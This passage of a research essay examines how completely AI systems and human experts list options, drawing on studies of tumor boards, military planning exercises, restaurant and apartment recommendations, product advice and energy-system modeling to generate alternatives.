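Yim and colleagues also found that oncologists often gave high ratings to AI texts that differed considerably from their own. One oncologist gave top marks throughout to a text with much less detail than the one they had written. These examples come from summaries of patients' histories, but doctors' lists of options also varied, especially in length. A doctor's list is probably just one of several that that doctor would accept.

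Most tumor-board studies measure concordance, the share of cases in which the model and the board make the same recommendation. *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors* (Palzer, Genchev and colleagues, 2026) reports it for 100 patients in Aachen, half with bile duct cancer and half with the most common type of liver cancer. GPT-5.4 matched the board in 80% of the bile duct cancer cases and 66% of the liver cancer cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 56% and 38%. Both models date from early 2026 and ran with their reasoning modes off.

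Palzer and colleagues warn that concordance doesn't measure correctness. It doesn't measure coverage either. Claude tended to offer a wider range of treatments instead of one clear choice, which may have lowered its concordance, although a menu of options should offer a wider range. Claude also asked for further tests in 22 of the 50 bile duct cases, while ChatGPT did so in five.

A smaller study in Mainz, *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (Buhr, Müller and colleagues, 2026), tested two small open-weight models on 17 patients with head and neck cancer. Google's Gemma listed the tumor board's preferred treatment for ten patients (59%) but ranked it first for only six (35%). OpenAI's gpt-oss listed it for seven (41%) and ranked it first for all seven. Gpt-oss therefore did slightly better on concordance, while Gemma did better on coverage of the board's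 choice. With so few patients, chance could explain either difference, but a hospital choosing a model to list treatment options should look at coverage.

When a board and a model disagree, later events don't always show which was right. In four of the bile duct cases in Aachen, the board recommended surgery and ChatGPT's advice was more cautious about operating. Surgeons completely removed the tumor in two of these patients, who were still alive at follow-up. In the other two, they found during the operation that they could not remove it, and both patients later died. A list that included both surgery and its main alternatives would have been useful in all four cases, whichever choice was better.

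### Using a model to check the board

The comparison can also run in reverse, with a tumor board's recommendations as the menu and the model's as the rival list. *Large language model processing capabilities of ChatGPT 4.0* (Schmutz, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT's recommendations with those of a molecular tumor board in Augsburg for 20 consecutive real cases. ChatGPT recommended a median of three treatments per patient, while the board recommended one. The board suggested a median of two diagnostic tests and ChatGPT one, but that difference could be due to chance.

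The board's job was to recommend treatments, and it may have considered the others and found them too weak, so these numbers don't mean that it overlooked two treatments per patient. For one patient with an aggressive brain tumor, ChatGPT proposed several treatments and the board proposed none. That case was also among the three with the largest share of ChatGPT recommendations based on weak evidence. Across all cases, that share averaged 15% according to one reviewer and 6% according to the other, while the board made no such recommendations. The researchers would have had to ask the board's members to find out which treatments it had missed.

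Schmutz and colleagues also gave each set of recommendations a score that rewards both length and accuracy:

score = correct recommendations ÷ (correct + incorrect recommendations + 1)

A list with two correct recommendations and no incorrect ones scores 2/3, or 0.67, and so does a list with eight correct and three incorrect ones (8/12). The first list is safer, but the second contains more good options. ChatGPT's median score was 0.67 according to both reviewers, and the board's was 0.75 or 0.67, depending on the reviewer. These similar scores therefore don't show that the lists were similar, and the formula doesn't count the options either side left out.

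ChatGPT's list changed between attempts. The researchers asked about each patient three times, and the repeated answers added new drug classes in 18 of the 20 cases and dropped a previously listed class in five. An auditor who wants to use a model to generate a rival list should therefore run it several times and pool the results.

The models have improved since then. Schmutz and colleagues retested four of the cases with an August 2025 version of GPT-4o, which scored 0.88 on average. Even a list with no errors has to contain at least seven correct recommendations to score that high, so these lists must have been fairly long as well as accurate.

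The Mainz study came closer to an audit because the board members could respond to the models' recommendations. They discussed each patient as usual, without knowing which cases the models had processed, and saw the recommendations only after reaching a decision. In one of the 17 cases, Gemma flagged an incidental CT finding that nobody had followed up, and the board added a follow-up examination to its recommendation. The finding was already in the patient's file, so Gemma had identified an oversight rather than a new treatment option.

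One case in 17 is 6%, but with so few patients the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to 29%. The study's rules also kept the number down, because the ethics committee allowed the board to change its recommendation only if a model's output included something the board had overlooked or misjudged. A different treatment that was just as good would not have counted, although it would belong on a menu.

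In 30% of their individual ratings, board members thought that Gemma's answer could improve the decision, and in 27% they thought it contained something potentially hazardous. For gpt-oss, the figures were 23% and 17%. Both models were small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, so patient data stayed inside the hospital, but their size also made them much weaker than the leading models of 2026.

### How much one person leaves out

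None of the tumor-board studies measured how complete the specialists' lists were. Psychologists at the University of Oklahoma studied how completely people in general list their options around 1980. They called the task act generation, meaning thinking up possible actions before choosing among them. Gettys (1983) summarizes the experiments in *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes*, and Gettys, Pliske and colleagues (1987) published the central ones in *An evaluation of human act generation performance*.

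In one experiment, students suggested ways to relieve a parking shortage at their university. The researchers pooled the suggestions and arranged them in a tree. The main branches were broad strategies, such as building new parking lots, sharing transportation, changing the parking rules and reducing the number of people who needed to park. The smaller branches were specific actions. Other people rated how useful the actions were, and the researchers compared each student's suggestions with the best ones in the whole tree. They treated the pooled list as a minimum set of options.

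The typical student came up with two or three good ideas out of more than 25. When asked how many good ideas they had missed, students usually guessed three to five. Gettys compared these unnoticed gaps to high blood pressure, a "silent" disease. Paying students for better ideas or more ideas made little difference, and neither did using a different tree or having experts rate the actions.

Engelmann and Gettys (1983), in *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, then tested people who knew their subject. They asked 12 psychology graduate students how their own department could keep attracting talented, motivated graduate students. The students had no time limit, and most took about an hour and a half. When they said they had run out of ideas, the experimenter asked them to continue, and they then had another week to think of more.

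Together, the participants produced 180 distinct actions. The average participant had thought of 26 of these, or 14%, and the most productive one 63, or 35%. The extra week added only 2.3 actions per person, counted before the researchers removed duplicates. Other people's lists therefore supplied far more missing actions than extra time did.

These percentages make the lists look worse than they were, because the 180 actions included many minor or impractical ones. Ten of the 12 participants suggested giving students more money, the highest-rated action, and every participant had ideas in at least four of the five broad strategies. A specialist can therefore miss most of the options and still think of the best one and most of the main kinds.

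These participants may have done well for reasons other than their knowledge of the subject. In a second experiment, the same graduate students and 12 undergraduates suggested ways for a foreign student to get by without money or a regular job. The graduate students had no special expertise in this problem, but their ideas covered 8.0 branches of the tree on average, compared with 4.9 for the undergraduates. The graduate students also scored almost twice as high on a test of thinking up unusual uses for common objects.

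Engelmann and Gettys concluded that a general ability to produce varied ideas mattered more, though they left the effect of expertise open. In related experiments, car mechanics and curriculum advisers had listed possible explanations in their own fields almost as incompletely as non-experts did. An auditor who needs a panel should therefore look for specialists who are good at thinking of alternatives, and these may not be the most senior ones.

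### Why specialists should write their lists separately

A tumor board should miss fewer options than any one of its specialists would alone, but the Oklahoma experiments suggest that it misses more than the same specialists would if they made separate lists and pooled them. In one experiment, participants saw which classes a student had taken and listed the student's possible majors. One person's list had a 34% chance of including the right major. The chance was 43% when four people made a list together, and 54% when four people worked separately and the researchers pooled their lists.

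The parking problem gave a similar result. Two people working separately did significantly better than one person alone when their lists were pooled, but pairs who talked to each other did not. None of the participants were doctors, and a tumor board also has to weigh the options, which may well require discussion. For an audit, though, each specialist could send in a list before the meeting.

Seeing someone else's suggestion first can also narrow what people think of. In an experiment Gettys describes, participants guessed what a place might be from a few clues, including that it had unusual smells and most people stayed only briefly. Those who first heard the suggestion "bakery" tended to add pleasant places, such as a restaurant or a flower shop, while those who heard "dump" were more likely to add places such as a chemical plant or a public restroom. This supports the rule that specialists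 should write their lists before they see the AI's menu.

If they have already seen it, one of the laboratory's remedies may help. The researchers asked participants for another answer that fitted the clues for a different reason, and the bias almost disappeared among those who found one. Similarly, a doctor who has read a list of drugs could try to name a treatment that works differently from all of them.

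### Thirty times as many battle plans

Tumor boards usually settle on one or two treatments, but military planners often want to keep many plans open, and software can produce hundreds. In 2025 the US Air Force compared human planners with AI tools in DASH, a series of experiments in Las Vegas. In the second experiment, DASH-2, six companies and one Air Force team built tools to choose the best available weapon for a given target.

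Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an Air Force public affairs article, that the machines generated 30 times more options than human-only teams and made recommendations in less than ten seconds. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem.

Major General Robert Claude gave much smaller numbers in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He told reporters that the human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. The AI total is only about three times the human one, and neither article explains how the Air Force counted plans. Claude added that some of the AI plans would not have worked. Their errors were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right sensor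 in certain weather.

Henley instead describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". He also mentions one tool whose recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and says a single adjustment would have raised that rate above 90%. If a tool produced 300 plans and 70% were valid, commanders would have 210 usable plans, but someone would first have to find the 90 bad ones. If the errors were subtle, finding them would take expertise and time, which could cancel much of the gain in speed.

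A list of 300 valid plans may contain few different ideas. For example, five aircraft, four weapons, three routes and five takeoff times can be combined in 5 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 300 ways. All 300 plans could be feasible, but every one would be an airstrike, so the list would have no plan to jam the target's communications or to wait for better information. A human team that proposed one airstrike, one jamming operation and a delay would cover more kinds of action with only three plans.

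DASH-3, held in the fall of 2025, set broader problems, such as protecting a disabled ship or rerouting aircraft after damage to their base. Military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human planners' plans. The machines took less than a minute, while the human planners typically took about 19 minutes.

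These figures compare the best machine with typical human performance, and the Air Force did not publish the other tools' results. The conditions also favored the software. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the program, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* that the organizers had deliberately put people under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. Both sides received about 20 pages of background documents, but the company behind the best tool had reworked all the data into a form its software could use. Still, the result is strong evidence that a well-prepared tool can produce valid plans much faster than people in this situation.

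The published accounts don't show that the tool's list was complete. They don't give the number of distinct plans from the humans or the tool, the overlap between the two lists, or any good plan that one found and the other missed. Even if 97% of a tool's plans were valid, it could still have omitted the best one. About half of the human plans were viable, and some of those may have used ideas that no machine proposed.

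The Air Force could probably answer these questions by auditing the plans it already has, treating plans that differ only in details such as route or timing as the same plan. It would also help to repeat the exercise with experienced planners who have enough time, because people working under pressure on unfamiliar problems produce a weak rival list.

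## Venues, products and homes: checking AI lists against a known market

An auditor can list all the options in a market, such as the restaurants or rental apartments in a town, and check which ones an AI system left out. Tumor boards and teams of battle planners have no such complete list. The studies in this section all test AI systems directly.

### A census of cafés, restaurants and bars

Pitenin (2026), in *Invisible to the Machine*, tried to count every food and drink venue that Google listed in Canggu and Ubud, two tourist areas of Bali. Google's service returns at most 20 places per search, so Pitenin divided the map into cells and kept splitting any cell that returned exactly 20, down to a radius of 130 meters. The final count was 4,776 venues.

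Pitenin then put 96 questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, all with web search. The questions came from eight kinds of customer, such as a remote worker who wants a quiet café or a family with small children. With repeats, the four systems gave 2,208 answers.

Those answers contained 9,791 recommendations but only 689 different venues, so 85.6% of the census never appeared. Obscurity explains only part of this, since 72.6% of the venues with at least 50 Google ratings were also missing. The recommendations were spread beyond a few favorites. The most recommended venue received 1.9% of them, and the top 25 together received 28.5%.

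Venues with more information about them online were more likely to be recommended. With other factors held equal, the odds of a recommendation were 1.92 times as high for a venue with its own website and 1.54 times as high for one with listed prices. The odds also rose with the number of reviews and the number of mentions elsewhere on the web. A venue's star rating made no detectable difference to whether it appeared, but among the venues in an answer, those with higher ratings were more likely to come first.

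These associations may not be causal, since a well-run café may have both a website and other qualities that get it recommended. Pitenin's company, Norly, sells review-management and AI-visibility tools, so it benefits from a finding that reviews matter. But it published its analysis plan in advance and reported that a listing on Foursquare, a rival directory, didn't help, although it had designed part of the study to find the opposite.

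Written records of a business can remain after it closes. The assistants recommended 14 permanently closed venues a total of 93 times, while only one name looked invented. A list of policy options could similarly include a grant program that has ended. Coverage doesn't measure this, so a council would have to check for it separately.

Even this census was incomplete. Pitenin compared it with Foursquare's directory, using capture-recapture, and estimated that about 9,400 food businesses existed under the broadest definition, roughly twice as many as the census listed. Most of the extra entries Pitenin checked were small stalls, hotel bars and similar venues, which the assistants hardly ever name, so including them would raise the share of missing venues to about 93%.

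Pitenin therefore calls 85.6% a minimum. But about 1,300 mentions of venues remained unverified, and some may refer to census venues under other names, which would lower the figure. Even if each of these mentions referred to a different census venue that the count had missed, 57% of the census would still never have appeared, so the main finding holds although the exact percentage is uncertain.

### Missing from one answer or from all of them

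Answers recommended between four and five venues on average, and so omitted nearly the whole census. The omissions also changed from one attempt to the next. Pitenin measured this by dividing the number of venues that two answers shared by the number that appeared in either. Two lists of five with two venues in common would score 2/8, or 0.25. Repeated answers from the same assistant to the same question scored between 0.22 and 0.45 on average, depending on the assistant. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) likewise reports substantial variation among answers to 117 product questions, each asked three times.

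*Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026), an audit of brand recommendations, treats each answer as one random draw in which a brand has some chance of appearing. It recommends reporting how often each brand appears over many answers, with an uncertainty interval. Pitenin collected 138 answers for each kind of customer in each area. If a café has a 5% chance of appearing in any answer, its absence from one answer means almost nothing, but the chance that it would be absent from all 138 is less than one in a thousand. A venue that appeared in none of them probably has an average chance of about 2% or less.

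The two kinds of omission hurt different people. A tourist who gets a good café loses little by not hearing of another, but a café that no assistant ever names loses customers from all of them. The same can happen with policy options. If a hundred towns that flood consult the same chatbot and it never mentions buyouts, each may still choose a decent flood wall, but none will learn how well a buyout works.

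A ballot is another complete list of options. Before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority compared four chatbots with two established online voting tools. According to *AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), the chatbots put either the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%. The University of Amsterdam (2025) adds that four other parties hardly ever appeared, even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly. A voter could not have seen this pattern from one conversation.

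### Whether the list left out something better

Pitenin did not establish how many of the missing venues would have suited each customer. Lo (2026), in *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, did this for apartments in New York. Lo invented 150 renters, each with a budget, a minimum number of bedrooms, a longest acceptable commute and a stated priority. An apartment was feasible for a renter if it met all three limits:

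rent ≤ budget, bedrooms ≥ minimum, commute ≤ maximum

Of the 3,885 real listings in the study, the median renter could have taken 511. Lo showed the model 120 listings per renter and asked for the best five. Forty met all of the renter's requirements, including the best ones for that renter's priority, and 80 narrowly failed one requirement. Since the model was given the best apartments, any failure to recommend them was an error in selection rather than search.

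Coverage is not very informative for such a short list, because five recommendations can include at most 12.5% of 40 feasible apartments, and less than 1% of 511, however well the model chooses. Lo therefore asked whether the list contained dominated apartments, those plainly worse than others in the pool. One apartment dominates another if its rent and commute are no higher, it has at least as many bedrooms, and it is better on at least one of the three.

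Here is an invented example for a renter who can pay $3,000 a month, needs one bedroom and will commute up to 45 minutes.

| Apartment | Rent | Commute | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2,900 | 30 minutes | 1 |
| B | $2,500 | 25 minutes | 1 |
| C | $2,200 | 40 minutes | 1 |
| D | $2,800 | 15 minutes | 1 |
| E | $2,950 | 35 minutes | 2 |
| F | $2,000 | 55 minutes | 1 |

F is too far away, which leaves five feasible apartments. Suppose a model recommends A and D. B dominates A, since it costs $400 less, is five minutes closer and has the same number of bedrooms. Nothing dominates D, because no other apartment is as close to work. Half of the list is therefore dominated. Replacing A with B would fix this, but coverage would stay at 2/5.

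The comparison's main advantage is that it requires no assumption about how much rent the renter would pay to save a minute of travel. This is also a limit, because a list of D and E contains no dominated apartment but would be useless to someone who mainly wants low rent and should have heard of C. Lo therefore also measured the rent gap, which is the median rent of the feasible apartments on the list minus the median rent of the five best apartments for the renter's priority.

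### What the renters lost

The models followed the stated requirements well. GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of the three, broke a requirement in 1.8% of its recommendations, compared with 66.6% for random picks. But 39.0% of its recommendations were apartments that another listing in the pool dominated, compared with 55.1% for random picks. The best dominating apartment was a median of $900 a month cheaper and 3.5 minutes closer to work than the recommended one.

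When Lo used ordinary code to remove the unfeasible listings first, the rule-breaking stopped, but the dominated share fell only to 34.8%.

The clearest test changed one sentence in the request, so that renters said rent mattered most instead of the commute. The median recommended rent fell by $646 a month, so the model responded to the change, but its recommendations still cost $606 a month more than the five cheapest feasible apartments in the pool. Giving the model an exact rule, to minimize rent and use the commute only to break ties within $50, made almost no difference. With Claude Opus 5, which cost about 45 times as much per call, the gap was still $593.

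The number of listings mattered more. Lo removed the unfeasible apartments and gave GPT-5.6 Luna the exact rule. The model's five recommendations included the cheapest apartment 93.7% of the time when it had 10 to choose from, 57.1% with 40 and 53.5% with 80. A computer program can easily sort a list by rent, and Lo recommends using one for that step.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in a simulated market where AI agents ordered meals for customers. Raising the number of search results from three to 100 lowered the value customers received by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Those models are old, and the agents tended to accept the first offer they received. Still, the two studies suggest that a longer list can lead an AI system to make a worse choice.

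Lo's 39% depends on the size of the pool. The share of recommendations that were dominated rose from 17.6% with about 20 feasible apartments in the pool to 51.1% with about 89, because a larger pool is more likely to contain something better. The rent gap stayed between $518 and $564 throughout. Reports of a dominance rate should therefore include the number of options in the pool.

The dollar amounts are also limited by the sample, since the listings came from roughly the most expensive eighth of the city's market. A dominated apartment may also have advantages the data did not record, such as better light or a better landlord, so dominance is strong but not conclusive evidence of a mistake.

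### Changing who is asking

Lo also tested whether some renters got worse lists. Each request came in four versions: one with no name, one with a name Americans tend to associate with white people, one with a name they tend to associate with Black people, and one in which the renter mentioned a city housing voucher. The listings and their order stayed the same.

Of 48 comparisons across the three models, 47 showed no significant difference after a correction for the number of tests. In the other, mentioning a voucher lowered Claude's rent gap by $27.60 a month, which helps the renter. Repeating an identical request changed the results more than changing the renter's identity did. Another 105 comparisons, of the income, rents and racial makeup of the recommended neighborhoods, also showed no significant differences.

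Lo's audit doesn't show that the models treat all renters alike, because they could only rank apartments they were given. Earlier studies let models choose neighborhoods themselves and found that they steered people toward different ones by race. A policy menu also depends on which options a model generates, and an audit with a fixed list can't detect bias in that step.

### Failing to list and failing to select

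Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026), in *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, measured both steps, listing products and choosing among them. They took requests for advice on cars, laptops and headphones from Reddit and asked Llama-70B, an open-weight model from 2024, for three lists of 20 products per request. They merged the lists, kept up to 40 names and checked whether any product from the Reddit replies was among them. They then had the model choose the best product from its own list, three times per request.

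The list included at least one product from the replies for 95.5% of laptop requests, 76.6% of car requests and 57.1% of headphone requests. Hallak and colleagues call this coverage, but it requires only one match, so it is a much easier test than including a large share of a reference set. When the list included such a product, the model chose one 47.0% of the time for laptops, 26.5% for cars and 39.3% for headphones. Multiplying the two rates gives the first column of this table, and the other columns follow by subtraction.

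| Request | Listed and chosen | Listed but not chosen | Not listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptops | 44.9% | 50.6% | 4.5% |
| Cars | 20.3% | 56.3% | 23.4% |
| Headphones | 22.4% | 34.7% | 42.9% |

For laptops, almost all the disagreement with Reddit arose when the model chose a product, while for headphones more of it arose when the model drew up the list. A longer list or a rival list can supply a missing product, but neither helps if the model would reject that product anyway.

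Newer models also listed a product from the replies more often for laptops than for headphones. On nearly the same requests, GPT-5.4 did so for 89% of laptop requests and 69% of headphone requests, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so for 91% and 76%.

Reddit replies cover only some of the available products, though, and many of the recorded names were not recommendations. An AI assistant reviewed the 197 names recorded for headphones and judged that 71 were fragments or not products, such as "Sony is", and that 30 were products nobody had endorsed. Only 40 of the 49 headphone requests had a genuine recommendation. With doubtful matches also removed, Llama-70B's lists included such a recommendation for 13 of those 40 requests. This strict count may be too low, because it could miss products listed under another name, but it shows how much the 57.1% figure depends on the matching rule.

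A disagreement with Reddit is not necessarily a mistake either. Hallak and colleagues showed six models their own car recommendation beside one from Reddit, without saying where either came from. The models chose the Reddit car, whichever was shown first, in only 1.9% to 6.5% of cases. For laptops, the two models tested did so in 10% to 11%. The models may have been right to prefer their own recommendations, or they may have repeated the same misjudgment. In the few cases where they switched, they judged an option better than the one they had recommended, much as Bond and colleagues' students recognized objectives they had failed to list.

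### Known to the model but not on its list

A product can be missing from a list even when the model has information about it. A model may be able to name thousands of cars, but a list of 40 has room only for those that the request makes likely enough. The model may also have left a car out as unsuitable.

Hallak and colleagues looked for signs of this by measuring how likely Llama-70B was to produce a given car's name, with and without the user's request. They tested one car from the replies to each of 156 requests. The model had left 69 of these cars off its lists. For 28 of the 69, the request made the name more likely. In a hypothetical case, a request might raise a car's chance of being named tenfold, from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, but dozens of other cars could still be more likely.

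The test measured how likely the model was to produce the car's name, not whether it knew the car's price or size, and it used a different prompt from the one that produced the lists. A simpler check is to name the missing option and ask the model to assess it. If a chatbot can describe the costs and benefits of buying out the lowest street, it didn't omit the buyout from its list for lack of knowledge, and a different prompt might get it to include the option.

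A council can separate listing from selection in a similar way. It could ask the model for 40 flood measures and then, in a new session, ask it to choose six of them. If the model lists the buyout but doesn't choose it, the council can still find it in the longer list, but if the model never lists it, the council needs a rival list.

### Policy questions without a census

No register lists every way to protect a town from flooding, reduce homelessness or respond to a competitor's new product, since people can invent new options, combine them or carry them out on a different scale. Human answers and pooled lists are the usual substitutes. For some narrower questions, though, the options can be counted in full. Once the council has decided to build a pumping station, it can count the vacant lots that might hold one. Lo suggests that dominance would also work for choosing loans, jobs and health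 plans.

The percentages from Bali and New York don't carry over to open questions, but some of the mechanisms might. If assistants favor cafés that have been written about extensively, they may also favor flood walls, which engineers have written about for generations, over a scheme that two villages have tried. None of these studies tested that, and a model that answers from memory could behave differently from one that searches the web.

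Dominance is harder to apply to policy. An apartment's rent is on the listing, but the cost of restoring a wetland is an estimate, and a small error could change which option dominates. Policy questions also involve more criteria. If two options are equally likely to win on each criterion and the criteria are unrelated, the chance that a particular one wins on all of them is 1/8 with three criteria and 1/64 with six. A menu of flood options judged on six criteria could therefore contain few dominated options and still be poor. Unlike a renter, who takes one apartment, a town can combine options, such as building a low wall and buying out a few houses, so an option that looks inferior by itself may belong in the best combination.

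A council could test a chatbot on a question with a known answer, such as which vacant lots meet the requirements for a pumping station. But if the council supplied the list of lots, a good result would show only that the chatbot can select from a list, not that it would have thought of other options, such as moving the houses.

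## Energy plans: searching for good options unlike those on the list

When numbers can describe every option, a computer can search for good ones that nobody has listed. Energy planners have done this for years. They write a plan for a country's electricity as a set of amounts, such as how much wind, solar and gas capacity to build. An optimizing model then finds the amounts that meet demand at the lowest cost, which gives the government only one option.

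An adversarial search looks for an option that beats those on the menu or differs sharply from them. Energy planners use a version called "modeling to generate alternatives," which looks for plans that cost only a little more than the cheapest one but are very different from it. The energy studies in this section tested planning models, not menus written by AI systems.

### How the search works

Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982), in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, described an early method for public planning and illustrated it with a land-use problem. They pointed out that a planning model always leaves out some issues because they are hard to measure, decision makers haven't revealed them, or nobody knows about them yet. Many plans may be nearly equal on the issues in the model but very different in other ways, and some may be much better on the issues it leaves out.

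Their method, called Hop, Skip and Jump, works as follows.

1. Find the cheapest plan and call its cost f*.

2. Choose a slack, which is the extra cost that decision makers would accept. With a slack of 5%, any plan that costs no more than 1.05 f* qualifies.

3. Search again with cost as a limit instead of the goal. The new goal is to use as little as possible of whatever the first plan used.

4. Repeat the search, avoiding what all the earlier plans used.

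In the version that Turan, Moret and Bardow (2025) describe in *ORACLE*, each new search solves this problem:

minimize w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … , subject to cost ≤ 1.05 f*

Here each x is the amount of one power source, and its weight w is the number of earlier plans that used it.

Suppose a town needs 100 units of electricity. Gas costs $50 a unit, wind $52 and solar $60, and the example ignores the weather. The cheapest plan costs $5,000, so the limit is $5,250.

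| Search | Gas | Wind | Solar | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | 100 | 0 | 0 | $5,000 |
| Avoid gas | 0 | 100 | 0 | $5,200 |
| Avoid gas and wind | 75 | 0 | 25 | $5,250 |

The second search replaces all the gas with wind. The third replaces as much gas and wind as it can with solar. Each unit of solar costs $10 more than a unit of gas, so the extra $250 pays for 25 units of solar.

The first plan alone would suggest that the town should rely on gas, but the second shows that it could do without gas for 4% more. Finding the second plan depends on the choice of slack. With a slack of 3%, the town could afford only 75 units of wind, and gas would look necessary.

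DeCarolis (2011), in *Using modeling to generate alternatives (MGA) to expand our thinking*, applied the technique to energy. Many energy modelers had dealt with an uncertain future by building larger, more complex models and running a few detailed scenarios. DeCarolis instead used a simple model of the US electricity sector to look for very different plans with similar costs. He argued that these plans are useful because they challenge preconceptions.

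### How much the near-cheapest plans vary

In *G-ORACLE*, Hajikazemi and Steinke (2026) explored a model of Europe's electricity system with a slack of 5%. For each technology, they found the smallest and largest capacity in any plan within the cost limit. The table shows five of their eight ranges.

| Technology | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| Onshore wind | 236 GW | 535 GW |
| Fixed solar panels | 184 GW | 1,290 GW |
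| Gas turbines | 220 GW | 366 GW |
| Battery storage | 0 | 2,336 GWh |
| Hydrogen storage | 0 | 164 TWh |

A rival list can show that another option exists, but these ranges also show what all the near-cheapest plans have in common. In this model, every such plan for Europe includes gas turbines and onshore wind, while batteries are optional.

However, the minimums depend on the model. *Trading off regional and overall energy system design flexibility* (2023), which studied a net-zero Europe, accepted only plans that stayed affordable under different costs, weather years and land-use limits. Those plans needed at least about 500 GW of onshore wind, twice the minimum in the table.

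The ranges also don't show which amounts a planner can combine. Schricker, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Low-Regret Energy System Transition Pathways with Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, measured this for an industrial site in Germany that needed an energy plan for 2025 to 2045. A plan qualified only if its cost stayed within a set percentage of the lowest possible cost in each of seven scenarios for future prices. When that percentage was 2.5%, fixing one decision typically left the others with 73% of their ranges.

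A slightly higher tolerance allowed much more variety. On average, the ranges were about 30% as wide at a tolerance of 2.5% as at 10%, and about 60% as wide at 3.5%.

But much of this variety came from equipment that the site would hardly use. A search that rewards difference can add an idle machine to a plan, much as padding can raise a list's coverage. Schricker and colleagues marked this surplus equipment but kept it in the results, because a spare machine could be useful in a power failure, which their model did not consider.

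Finding the ranges takes fairly little computing, since each technology needs only two searches, one for the minimum and one for the maximum. Mapping the combinations takes far more. Hajikazemi and Steinke needed 247 rounds to map them to within 4% of each range. They solved the full model twice in each round, with median times of 232 and 159 seconds, so the whole run would take about 27 hours at those speeds. Schricker and colleagues, who tracked 58 quantities instead of eight, ran about 16,000 optimizations for each tolerance.

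### Good plans that the search missed

Turan and colleagues tested how completely several of these methods explore the near-cheapest plans. They used a model of Switzerland's energy system in 2050 and tracked the capacity of six kinds of power source.

Their own method, ORACLE, relies on the fact that in a linear model, any mix of two near-cheapest plans is also near-cheapest. For the town, half gas and half wind costs $5,100, which is within the limit. The plans found so far and all their mixtures therefore form an inner region where every plan qualifies. A larger outer region contains every plan that the search has not yet ruled out. In each round, ORACLE finds the point in the outer region that is farthest from the inner one, then finds the qualifying plan closest to that point. The new plan expands the inner region, and if the point didn't qualify, ORACLE cuts it off the outer region.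 All the missing plans must lie between the two regions, so the gap between them limits how different a missing plan can be.

ORACLE narrowed the gap to 1 GW in 30 rounds and to 0.1 GW in 144. Searching in random directions cut it from about 40 GW to 4.5 GW in 200 rounds, while Hop, Skip and Jump hardly reduced it.

Turan and colleagues then looked for the qualifying plan that differed most from everything Hop, Skip and Jump had found. It combined large amounts of gas, wind and solar power. A planner with only the older method's list could have concluded that building a lot of wind power ruled out gas and solar. So even a method designed to produce alternatives can miss an important kind of plan, which a rival search can reveal.

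An auditor of a written list can only estimate how many options are missing. ORACLE can put a firm limit on what it has missed, but only for the quantities that the researchers chose to track. *What is redundant and what is not?* (2022) warns that a detailed energy model has a virtually infinite number of alternatives, and that no realistic amount of computing can find all the variety in technologies and locations.

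Nobody could read every near-cheapest energy plan. Carnegie Mellon University describes a project that sorted many such plans for reaching net-zero emissions in the US into groups and presented representative ones. One plan had lower emissions from electricity and removed more carbon dioxide from the air, while another used more electricity and captured more carbon where it was emitted. A council could choose between two such plans without studying hundreds of variations.

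### What Britain actually built

Researchers can rarely check whether the options missing from a menu mattered. In *Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?*, Trutnevyte (2016) did so for the UK's electricity system from 1990 to 2014. Trutnevyte gave a planning model the historical costs and demand, had it find the cheapest plan for the whole period, and compared that plan with what the country had built.

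The real system cost 16% more than the cheapest plan when the model discounted future costs by 3.5% a year, and 12% more when it discounted them by 8%. Trutnevyte also ran the comparison 500 times at each rate, varying the assumptions about costs, demand and technology. The extra cost ranged from 13% to 23% at the lower rate and from 9% to 17% at the higher one, so uncertain data alone could not explain the gap.

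A search with 5% slack would therefore have excluded the path the country took. In most runs, the gap was only about 5% by 2004 and grew after that.

The main difference was that companies built many more gas-fired power stations in the 1990s than the cheapest plan contained, and less coal and nuclear power. The model's costs did not include some reasons for this. The regulator wanted new companies to compete with the dominant electricity producers, and nuclear power had uncertain public support. Later, climate policy led to more renewable power than the cheapest plan contained. Brill and colleagues expected models to leave out issues like these.

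Some of the excess arose instead because the model had perfect foresight, so it allowed for the rise in gas prices after 2000 and the fall in demand after 2008. Planners in 1990 did not know about either, and could not have learned about them from a longer list of options.

Trutnevyte next generated 500 plans with a slack of 23% at the lower discount rate and 17% at the higher one. The plans varied widely, with the capacity of individual sources such as coal, gas and nuclear power differing by 10 to 40 GW. Across the runs with varied assumptions, the real system's costs and emissions fell within the range of these plans. The result for costs is weak evidence, because Trutnevyte had set the slack at the largest excess already found. The result for emissions is more informative, but a wide enough set of plans will include almost any outcome. Trutnevyte also notes that one of the plans would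 match what really happened only by luck.

In this comparison, a menu with only the cheapest plan left out the path the country later followed, but that doesn't show that a longer menu would have led to a better decision. The real path was worse on the one criterion the model measured, and Trutnevyte did not put a value on the competition that path brought.

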